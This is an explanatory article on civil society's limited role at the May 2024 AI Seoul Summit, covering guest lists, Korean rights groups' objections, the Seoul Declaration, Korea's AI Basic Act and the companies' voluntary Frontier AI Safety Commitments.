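# Civil society at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024: participation and criticism

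## How the summit was organised and who was invited

The AI Seoul Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Heads of government met by video on the first day, and technology ministers met in Seoul on the second. The summit produced the Seoul Declaration, a non-binding statement by ten countries and the European Union, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges by 16 companies. Civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, trade unions, charities and independent research institutes) had a small role in the summit. Some of these organisations objected to their limited role and to what the governments and companies agreed.

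### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The British government devoted the first summit to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. The topic was close to the concerns of the safety community, the researchers and campaigners who worry mainly about severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, who helped plan the event, expected about 100 attendees, split roughly between cabinet ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. The main diplomatic result was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies to test advanced AI systems and study their risks.

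Korea agreed at the time to co-host a "mini summit" by video conference six months later, to review progress and prepare the agenda for a full summit in France, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*. By April 2024 the two hosts had added an in-person day for ministers. On 29 April Reuters reported in *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024) that unnamed sources expected far fewer leaders and ministers than at Bletchley. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, had declined because of an injury. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was skipping the event to focus on the French summit. Canada and the Netherlands said they would not attend, and the European Union said three of its commissioners would not attend either.

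Canada's prime minister did join the leaders' meeting in the end, as did Věra Jourová, one of the three commissioners. But CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an analysis by a Washington think tank, confirmed afterwards that attendance was down overall, and treated this as normal for an event of its kind.

### The leaders' session

The video meeting on the evening of 21 May lasted a little over an hour and a half. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired it and invited the participants. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, listed as participants Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, together with the United Nations, the OECD and organisations developing AI. Australia endorsed the outcome documents but did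 not take part in the meeting. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' session.

The hosts announced in April that they would invite a select number of industry leaders to report on how they were keeping the safety promises made at Bletchley (UK government, *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, 2024). Some went beyond that brief, including Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, who warned of a world with only a few AI models and called for models suited to each region's culture.

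No account of the session records a civil society participant. CSIS mentioned only governments and a select group of companies, and the Japanese and Canadian governments added only the two international organisations. The fullest list of names comes from The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. Apart from the political leaders and the heads of the international bodies, it has eleven people, all under the heading of global AI companies:

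- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Lee Jae-yong of Samsung Electronics
- Lee Hae-jin of Naver
- Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI
- Anna Makanju of OpenAI
- Brad Smith of Microsoft
- David Zapolsky of Amazon Web Services
- Nick Clegg of Meta
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive

Schmidt is the one doubtful case, because the newspaper described him as the founder of a foundation. But Daum News' *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024) also gave the number of private-sector participants as eleven, which fits only if Schmidt is counted. Civil society therefore probably had no seat.

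The leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex at this meeting, and the companies announced their safety commitments the same day. It is hard to judge how much a seat at the meeting would have benefited civil society. A civil society guest would have had a chance to speak to heads of government, but probably no part in drafting the declaration, because officials normally settle the text before the leaders meet.

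### The ministers' session

The ministers met in person at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul on 22 May, from 2:20 to 5:40 in the afternoon. Lee Jong-ho, Korea's science minister, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired the meeting, which was the part of the summit proper open to civil society. The UK government announced in the official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), that "key figures from industry, academia and civil society" would join the governments. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications confirmed in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) that many people from academia and civil society attended, but did not name any.

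In the first half of the afternoon, participants discussed the work of the AI safety institutes and the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The second half dealt with energy use, effects on the labour market, mass-produced misinformation and bias. The programme lists no speakers apart from the two chairs, so it is not clear which civil society guests spoke, or for how long. The session ended with the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

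### The AI Global Forum

Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs organised a second conference, the AI Global Forum, alongside the ministers' session. It took place at the same venue and, according to CSIS, had mostly the same participants. The foreign minister, Cho (2024), called it a "multi-stakeholder platform" in *Opening Remarks*. The forum began at nine in the morning with a high-level roundtable and continued in the afternoon with expert sessions, which the organisers planned to stream publicly on YouTube, as The Asia Business Daily noted in *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*.

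The first expert session was about guaranteeing digital rights, a field in which rights groups have expertise. The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite* quoted six people: a Korean vice minister, a Polish digital official, a university president, the chairman of the Korea Software Industry Association, and managers from Amazon Web Services and Naver Cloud. Officials and industry appear to have been central to this session, even though the forum was the Korean government's main response to the demand for a broad conversation. The newspaper may have left speakers out, however, and other sessions may have had a different mix.

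The forum produced the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which was also a company document. Fourteen firms joined it, including Samsung, Naver, Kakao, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024).

### The documents and their signatories

Five documents came out of the two days, and later commentary sometimes runs them together.

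- The **Seoul Declaration** of 21 May sets out shared aims of safety, innovation and inclusivity. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union endorsed it.
- The **Seoul Statement of Intent**, annexed to the Declaration and backed by the same governments, concerns cooperation on the science of AI safety, including a network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies.
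- The **Frontier AI Safety Commitments**, also of 21 May, are the pledges of the 16 companies on managing severe risks from their models.
- The **Seoul Ministerial Statement** of 22 May contains a plan to work out at what level the risks of a frontier system become severe. It has the backing of 27 countries and the European Union.
- The **Seoul AI Business Pledge** of 22 May is a voluntary promise by 14 companies to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits.

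The ten countries behind the Declaration also backed the Ministerial Statement, along with 17 others: Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, according to the texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. China signed neither, but it sent people from government, companies, universities and civil society to Seoul, as the UK government, a co-host, stressed in its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

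Published counts of the countries that took part range from 19 to 30. The official participants list, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has 20 governments. Japan counted 19 at the ministers' session, the same governments without Italy, whose prime minister had joined by video the day before, so the list of 20 seems to cover both days. Twenty-seven governments backed the Ministerial Statement, including eight that were not on the list (Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria). China was on the list but did not sign.

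The higher figures probably describe invitations or membership. The "30 countries" in the programme are those participating in the International AI Safety Report, and Japan's foreign ministry, writing before the ministers met, put the number of invited countries at about 30. In a policy memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) wrote that Seoul brought together the same 28 participants as Bletchley. But their 28 include Brazil and Ireland, which are neither on the Seoul list nor among the signatories. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, helped lead Britain's preparations for Seoul, so the figure may well reflect whom the hosts invited. Twenty is the better figure for governments that attended.

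### The participants list

The same official list has nine entries under academia and civil society. Three are plainly academic: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and Seoul National University. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec with close ties to universities, is best put with them, though one could also call it an independent research institute. That leaves five organisations:

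- the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI
- the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank
- Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety
- the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI
- Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit that organises public testing of AI systems

Sixteen of the eighteen industry entries that follow are companies. The other two are the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi.

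The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) provides a list for Bletchley in almost the same format. It omits the United Kingdom, the host, so the table adds it to the Bletchley governments. The split within academia and civil society involves some judgement. "State or company-linked" covers bodies such as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Cohere's research arm, Cohere for AI.

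| Entries on the official list | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 | 20 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Industry | 40 | 18 |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
| – universities, academies and related institutes | 24 | 4 |
| – state or company-linked bodies | 4 | 0 |
| – other organisations | 18 | 5 |
| Total | 121 | 50 |

Every group had fewer entries on the Seoul list than on the Bletchley list, but some shrank much more than others. The number of governments fell by less than a third, and the number of industry entries by a little more than half. Academia and civil society entries fell by four fifths, and their share of the list dropped from 38 per cent to 18 per cent. They had outnumbered industry entries at Bletchley but were half as numerous at Seoul. The smaller format explains why the list was shorter, but not why academia and civil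 society lost so much more than the other groups.

The lists have limits as evidence. The Bletchley list dates from the day before that summit and records confirmed attendees, while the British government last updated the Seoul list three weeks after the event. Neither shows how large each delegation was or what its members were allowed to do. The Seoul list is also probably incomplete. It omits UNESCO, but LG (2024) reported signing an agreement at the venue with UNESCO officials who had come to Seoul for the summit. A few missing names would not explain a difference of 37, though.

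The Seoul list has no trade union, although the ministers discussed AI's effects on the labour market. Bletchley's list has none either. Three American organisations that work on civil rights and the present-day harms of AI were on the Bletchley list but not on Seoul's: the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology. AI safety organisations also lost places, including the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI, but two of the five remaining organisations, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, are from the safety community. No organisation from Africa or Latin America was left in this part of the list.

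The two Korean entries are both universities, so none of the host country's own rights groups appear. Absence from a list of participants does not prove that a group was not invited, as Mozilla's decision to skip Seoul shows. On the eve of the summit, however, six groups complained publicly in Minbyun's *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범을 마련할 것을* (2024) that organisations critical of the government's AI policy had not received invitations.

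## Objections to the guest list, the Seoul Declaration and the agenda

### The Korean joint statement

The six Korean groups that complained about the invitations did so in a joint statement of 20 May 2024. They were:

- the Digital Information Committee of Lawyers for a Democratic Society, an association better known as Minbyun
- the Institute for Digital Rights, which does research and public education
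- the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, a digital rights group
- People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic watchdog
- the Technology, Media and Culture Committee of Cultural Action
- Stop Healthcare Privatisation and Achieve Free Healthcare, a health campaign

The groups welcomed the growing international attention to the risks of AI and hoped that Seoul would turn abstract principles into more concrete rules. Their main complaint was that critics of the government's AI policy were "not even invited". Inclusion was one of the summit's three themes, and in the Korean text the groups accuse the organisers of damaging it from the start. In the slightly milder English version that Minbyun published, the exclusion undermines inclusion "inadvertently", a word with no equivalent in the Korean text.

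The official participants list includes no Korean rights group, which is consistent with the complaint but does not show why they were absent. The hosts may have kept critics out on purpose, or they may have filled a short list with institutions they already knew.

The groups also objected to secrecy. They wrote that the summit's official web page did not properly explain how the meeting would run or who would take part, and that people would find it hard to trust norms produced this way. They had a point, since the official programme named no civil society guests.

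The groups also objected to a few rich countries writing the rules for everyone. They wanted a more open forum where all countries could take part as equals, instead of an "elite club". Lee Jong-ho, the science minister, had described inclusion as sharing AI's benefits and respecting different languages and cultures. The groups replied that developing countries and marginalised people should help govern AI, not only receive or buy it.

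This criticism applies better to the Seoul Declaration, whose ten signatory countries are all wealthy, than to the Ministerial Statement, which India, Kenya and other developing countries also backed. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that the pattern is wider, and that international frameworks such as the OECD's AI principles have gained influence without involving most countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. The Seoul Declaration welcomes those principles and supports a code of conduct from the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. But it also welcomes a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024, so its signatories were not relying only on rich countries' documents.

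Finally, the groups wanted binding law in Korea. The science ministry had defended the lack of penalties in an AI bill then before the National Assembly, saying that excessive regulation might hold back the industry. The groups found this hard to reconcile with the ministry's own warnings about deepfakes. They cited the European Union's AI Act and an American executive order, and asked the next National Assembly for a substantive law. They also asked governments for international rules, so that companies could not evade domestic ones.

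### Paragraph 7 of the Declaration

Paragraph 7 of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) is about participation. In it, the leaders "affirm the importance" of active collaboration among governments, the private sector, academia and civil society. They also recognise that AI will affect all states, and promise that they "will actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governing it.

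Computer Weekly, a British technology publication, judged that most of the Seoul Declaration repeated what governments had agreed at Bletchley, but counted the commitment to include people among the additions. The Bletchley Declaration had noted only that inclusive action mattered.

The second sentence of paragraph 7 is the only place in the Declaration where the leaders wrote "we will"; elsewhere they recognise, support, welcome, strive and aim. But they did not set a date, name a forum or arrange for anyone to check that they kept the promise. The phrase "international stakeholders" follows a clause about states, so a host could plausibly keep the promise by inviting more governments and no trade unions. It offers stakeholders a part in conversations but not in decisions. Because the Declaration is non-binding, nobody could enforce the promise, and a critic could show that a government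 had broken it only if that government had consulted almost no one. In practice, civil society groups can quote the sentence when they ask for an invitation.

### Unions, affected communities and the safety institutes

The Ada Lovelace Institute was also dissatisfied, although it was on the participants list, unlike the Korean groups. Matt Davies, its UK public policy lead, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that Seoul had "not necessarily" remedied the lack of union and civil society representation. This was a cautious assessment, since civil society's share of the participants list had shrunk considerably since Bletchley. Before Seoul, more than 100 unions and civil society organisations had signed an open letter calling the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity", partly because it left out workers and others whom AI directly affects.

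Davies was also concerned that civil society had had relatively little contact with the leaders of the AI safety institutes and little presence on their boards, where it might have helped to set priorities. He wanted the institutes to take on more socio-technical expertise, meaning knowledge of how a system behaves among the people and institutions that use it. They could then help regulators examine AI in real use, in addition to testing models before release. A place on a board would probably give civil society more influence than a place at a summit, because an institute decides what to test throughout the year.

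Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns on data governance, attributed the narrowness of the field to technology companies, which fund much academic research on AI and own the computing power that researchers need. He said that people who become experts have therefore learned from a limited range of perspectives, and that the institutes then recruit them. He called this an insidious form of regulatory capture, in which the rules for an industry come to serve that industry's interests. He wanted governments to build expertise that does not depend on company money, and to hear from affected communities, workers who will have to introduce AI, and workers who stand to lose by it.

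He offered no figures on where the institutes' staff came from, but some facts support his view. Shortly before the summit, the British institute announced an office in San Francisco, to be near the leading AI companies and the local talent. The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued in mid-May that the British institute could test models only with the companies' consent. Many evaluators had told its researchers that current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators. But an institute that tests frontier AI needs staff who understand it, and in 2024 many of those people worked in industry. Hiring them is not in itself capture, though the danger is greater if nobody else has a say in what they test.

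Imane Bello, who led the Future of Life Institute's work on the summits, largely agreed with Cantwell-Corn about funding. She said many talented people would gladly work for the common interest, but there was no independent funding for them. Eleanor Lightbody, chief executive of the AI company Luminance, also asked for more voices from outside big tech, though she had start-ups in mind.

### Which risks to discuss

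At Bletchley, critics in industry and civil society had complained that the agenda dwelt on speculative future risks and neglected existing harms. The Seoul hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. President Yoon presented the wider scope as an achievement in his opening speech, but others thought it was a mistake.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, was the most outspoken of the critics. The Guardian interviewed him at the summit for *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024). He feared delay. He recalled that when Enrico Fermi built the first reactor with a self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942, leading physicists understood at once that a bomb might be only a few years off. The first test came three years later. Tegmark saw AI models that can pass for human in conversation as the same kind of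 warning about systems that people might lose control of. Yet The Guardian reported that only one of three high-level groups at Seoul dealt directly with safety, and that this group also covered privacy breaches and job losses.

Tegmark blamed industry lobbying, which he compared to that of the tobacco companies. Articles linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1955, but by his account regulation took until 1980 because the tobacco industry worked so hard to distract people.

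Tegmark's critics accuse companies of the reverse, talking about hypothetical catastrophes to draw attention away from the harm their products do now. Tegmark found this far-fetched, because it would mean that an executive such as Sam Altman of OpenAI was trying to escape regulation by telling everyone that AI might kill them. He thought it more likely that company leaders felt trapped, just as a tobacco executive who wanted to stop selling cigarettes would lose the job. He concluded that only a government can impose safety standards, and that it has to impose them on every company.

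The agenda widened, and CSIS, which on the whole defended the summit, accepted that the complaint about dilution "has some merit". Bletchley had stood out among many diplomatic meetings on AI because it dealt only with safety. It is much less certain that lobbying caused the change. Tegmark named no company that had pressed for it and no official who had given way. Korea's interest in promoting its industry could also explain the wider agenda, as could civil society groups' calls since Bletchley for attention to present harms. Severe risks still had a place in the first half of the ministers' session.

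Cantwell-Corn regarded the change as the main good thing about the summit. He welcomed the attention to known harms and singled out the £8.5 million in research grants that Britain announced for "systemic AI safety", the study of AI's effects on society as a whole. This research could cover the future of work, whether people can exercise their rights, the distribution of public services and the market power of a few companies. He said many of these questions had less to do with AI than with long-running arguments about monopoly and who wins and loses from new technology.

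Tegmark and Cantwell-Corn disagreed less than this suggests. Tegmark agreed that AI already causes harm, through bias for example, and said that governments could deal with both present and future risks. He objected to addressing only the present ones, which he likened to ignoring climate change because a hurricane is due this year. Cantwell-Corn was pleased that the agenda now covered inclusivity and present harms, but had no particular reason to welcome innovation, the other new theme. The wider agenda combined a change that civil society had asked for with one that suited business.

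Twenty-five experts on AI and its governance also warned, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, that existing governance plans fall "critically short". They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died in March 2024. The paper first appeared in 2023, and *Science* published it on 20 May 2024, the same day as the Korean statement.

The experts complained that governments were doing too little, not that they were discussing too much. They wrote that addressing present and future harms "is not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar mechanisms and solutions. They credited governments with first steps, but pointed out that the measures so far were often voluntary, covered few countries and left out military systems and those still in development. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of publications on AI concerned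 safety, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

The main proposal for governments in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" was a set of policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities. Strict requirements would apply at once if progress is fast and relax if it slows, so governments could act without first agreeing on how quickly AI will advance. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system keeps risk within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers do. The paper also called for governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and, if necessary, halt it.

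Philip Torr, one of the paper's 25 co-authors, tied it to the summit in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* and said it was time to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments. The six Korean groups had asked for nearly the same thing. People worried about human rights and those worried about losing control of AI disagreed over priorities, but on the eve of the summit both found governments too vague.

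### Defences of the summit

CSIS based its defence on the AI safety institutes. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, Korea and Canada had followed Britain and the United States in announcing one, and the European Union had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job. CSIS thought the plan to link these bodies in a network had brought the idea to international scale, and it expected governments' capacity to deal with AI safety to grow dramatically.

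Most of the people Computer Weekly interviewed also considered this the summit's biggest achievement. That is fair, but capacity was growing from very little. The University of Oxford noted that the American institute had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the US Food and Drug Administration. Adding institutes also doesn't answer Davies's objection, because he found civil society missing from the institutes, among other places.

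Bello judged the summit more favourably than her colleague Tegmark did. "I think it was a success," she wrote a week later, in a post included in the Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, which also describes Tegmark's criticism. She had already told Computer Weekly that cooperation among the institutes was a very practical result, although the network still needed a coordinator. The participating governments had unanimously welcomed the interim scientific report, which could now inform policy. In her view, the summits were also the only international forum where safety dominated the agenda, and one of the few where the United States and China met. She wanted the discussions to cover all risks.

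Bello and Tegmark were probably judging the summit by different standards. It had produced a good deal compared with other diplomatic meetings on AI, but much less than Tegmark believed the danger required.

The fullest defence of a short guest list came in early 2025, in the Oxford-led memo on the future of the summits by Velasco and colleagues. They argued that a summit open to every country would have the most legitimacy but might struggle to agree on anything or might water down the result. A small group can reach decisions, but it looks like "a small club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world". They clearly knew this objection, which the Korean groups had raised.

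They proposed two tracks. In the first, a core group of governments would negotiate on the governance of advanced AI. Members would qualify by criteria such as national AI capability, expert talent, jurisdiction over leading developers and regulatory experience. The suggested members were the European Union and 15 countries, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates. The leading AI companies would join the governments, perhaps as observers. The second track would bring in more countries and a wider range of participants to discuss how AI could serve the public interest and how it might affect society.

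The argument for a small core group is sensible for governments but weaker for everyone else. Velasco and colleagues called the perspectives of civil society essential, and elsewhere warned against token participation, but they reserved no place for civil society in the first track. They wanted companies there because companies build the systems and would have to carry out what governments agreed. That does not justify leaving others out, and two or three observers from unions or rights groups would hardly have made the group unmanageable. The division of topics also has a drawback. They advised governments to concentrate their political declarations on the first track, but work, inequality and other wider effects on society would mostly have fallen to the second, where governments would promise less.

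The memo had 30 authors, among them Bengio, Bello and two employees of Google DeepMind, and not all of them necessarily supported every recommendation.

### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after the summit, by 260 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions, according to 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. Less than two weeks earlier, the Assembly had impeached President Yoon, the summit's co-host, for declaring martial law. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

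The six groups had wanted a different law. Byoung-il Oh, the president of Jinbonet, wrote for APC, an international network of digital rights organisations, that civil society had supported legislation and had even wanted it quickly. But the bill went through only two meetings of the review subcommittee, and in Oh's account no lawmaker spoke up for the public's safety and rights. Oh objected that the Act bans no uses of AI, that its duties on "high-impact" systems cover too few companies, and that its penalties are inadequate. Oh also objected that the Act defines the people whom AI affects but gives them no rights or remedies, does not require makers of general-purpose AI to disclose their training data, and entirely exempts systems for defence or national security.

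Yeo-kyeong Chang, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, said the science ministry had shut civil society out of the drafting of the Act. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's 2026 interview *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, she added that the ministry had not consulted the National Human Rights Commission either, although the Act provides for assessments of AI's impact on basic rights. Chang and Oh both lead groups that signed the 2024 statement, so they are hardly neutral. Still, with two subcommittee meetings and a single vote against, the debate does not seem to have been thorough.

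The government has since given civil society a larger role. In late March 2026 the science ministry set up a group of about 50 people to review the Act, with separate divisions for academics and lawyers, industry, and civil society. A smaller team that includes the division heads began drafting amendments in September. An official at the agency that runs the process said the team might write alternative versions of an article where opinions clashed sharply. There is no record of civil society having a comparable role in drafting at the Seoul summit. The ministry will still decide what to do with the proposals, after talks with other agencies, and it planned to act in the last quarter of the year.

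The ministry also consulted the public on a set of national AI ethics principles. According to *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점* (최, 2026), it received 116 written comments on its first draft and added accountability as a separate principle in response. The principles have no legal force, so companies are free to ignore them.

Two of the gaps on Oh's list are back on the political agenda. In September 2026 twelve lawmakers introduced a bill that would let people demand an explanation or a review of a decision made by AI, according to 김 (2026), in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates government policy, resolved to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security, where the government will pursue a separate law (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). That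 law could restrain military and security uses of AI or mainly make them easier.

The committee did not reassure Chang, because citizens' and workers' groups had very few seats on it. Her best example of influence, in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an ‘AI-Based Society’*, was a campaign outside official channels that stopped a justice ministry project to track "suspicious" behaviour at airports with AI. By then, contractors had trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records.

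Digital rights, women's and environmental groups formed the coalition AI Civil Action around the time the ministry set up its review group. They called a forum in Seoul for the afternoon of 6 November, the day of the committee's decision. The invitation, 디지털정의네트워크's *폭주하는 AI를 멈춰라* (2026), urged people to attend so that industry and government would not decide the direction of AI by themselves.

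## What the companies promised and why critics wanted law

The Korean groups had wanted binding rules, but the summit produced only voluntary pledges from companies. The main pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, have eight clauses.

The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). That brought the total to 20. DeepSeek did not join, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that it and 16 other Chinese companies had signed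 similarly worded domestic commitments in December 2024.

Lee Jong-ho, the Korean science minister, said that the companies had drawn up the pledges with the two host governments. He hoped that companies would keep talking to academia and civil society, but he did not say that either had helped draft the pledges. His statement is in the UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

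### The eight clauses

Each company promised that, before the French summit, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models. The commitments cover what the framework should contain and how the company should act on it. The table is based on the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

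| Clause | What each company promised | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment | Which tests to run, and when it is appropriate to test during training or use outside evaluators |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close its models are to them | Where the thresholds lie, and which "trusted actors" to consult |
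| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Which measures to take |
| IV | To set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold | Whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | To follow clauses I to V and assign responsibility and sufficient resources for them | Who is responsible, and what counts as sufficient |
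| VII | To be open with the public about clauses I to VI | Whether openness would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information |
| VIII | To explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved | Whether to involve any |

Clauses II and IV matter most. A company can define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. It should explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also take advice from trusted actors, including the government of the country where it is headquartered, "as appropriate". But *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, makes clear that the company itself decides what is intolerable. There was no public standard to compare its choice with, because the governments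 at Seoul had only set an ambition to develop proposals on severe risks.

When a model reaches a threshold, the company first looks for mitigations, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It then estimates the remaining risk and may continue only if it judges that this risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation is good enough, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the document, and Yoshua Bengio singled it out for praise.

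A note to the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it does not give anyone outside the company the right to make that assessment or see the evidence. There is no penalty for breaking a pledge, no complaints procedure and no way to expel a signatory, so a company that breaks its word mainly risks its reputation. Companies may also change their approach, as long as they explain why in public.

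### An invented example

Suppose a company's framework treats the risk of biological weapons as intolerable if its model enables more than 30 per cent of people without laboratory training to draw up a workable plan for growing a dangerous pathogen. In the company's own test, 26 per cent succeed, so the model is just below the threshold. An outside evaluator gives its volunteers twice as long, and 33 per cent succeed.

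The framework does not fix the length of the test, so the company has to choose which result to rely on. If it accepts the higher result, it can add a filter that blocks questions about pathogens and run the test again. This time 9 per cent succeed. The evaluator then finds that a determined user can get round the filter, and the company has to decide how many such users there are and how much they matter. It could withhold the model or release it. It could also raise the threshold to 40 per cent and publish its reasons. It could keep the evaluator's findings from the public on the grounds that they would help an attacker, and they may well do so.

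A cautious company and a hasty one could make opposite decisions and both plausibly say they had kept the commitments. Some discretion was hard to avoid in 2024, when tests of this kind were new and a number fixed at Seoul might have been wrong. But the company making these judgements also loses money if it delays. Eleanor Lightbody, who runs an AI company, told Computer Weekly that firms with "skin in the game" cannot be expected to mark their own homework.

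### What clause VIII gives civil society

Clause VIII is the only one of the eight that mentions civil society. Under it, a company must explain how governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its safety framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows the framework.

The words "if at all" make this only a duty to disclose. A company that involves nobody can keep its promise by saying so. Clauses I and II encourage companies to use outside evaluators and trusted advisers, but companies choose them and need not include a union or a rights group. Summaries sometimes overstate the disclosure clause. Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that companies should engage external actors in these tasks, which the text does not require.

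Disclosure still has some value. If companies answer honestly, outsiders who read the answers can compare them and ask why one company lets independent researchers examine its framework and another does not. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments as a whole to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks what AI companies do about safety, rated the form of the pledges highly. Part of him thought they were about the best one could hope for, short of every company adopting one specific policy, and he was glad that Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and a Chinese company had joined. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks, and he found that people paid almost no attention to what these said or whether the companies followed them, so a company could perhaps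 publish an empty framework without anyone noticing.

He also thought that a framework's quality depends on where the thresholds lie and whether the mitigations are sufficient, which are hard to settle in a general pledge. He regretted that the text did not cover companies' internal use of their own models, which could be the source of much of the risk.

### The argument for binding rules

Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the most developed case against relying on pledges. With its unstated first step added, his argument runs as follows:

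1. Holding back a model costs a company money and may let a rival overtake it.
2. In a voluntary system the company can walk away when a promise becomes too expensive.
3. Governments then have little to bargain with, and the industry largely writes the rules.
4. A regulator that can keep a product off the market does have something to bargain with.
5. Governments should therefore take that power first, and negotiate detailed standards with the companies afterwards.

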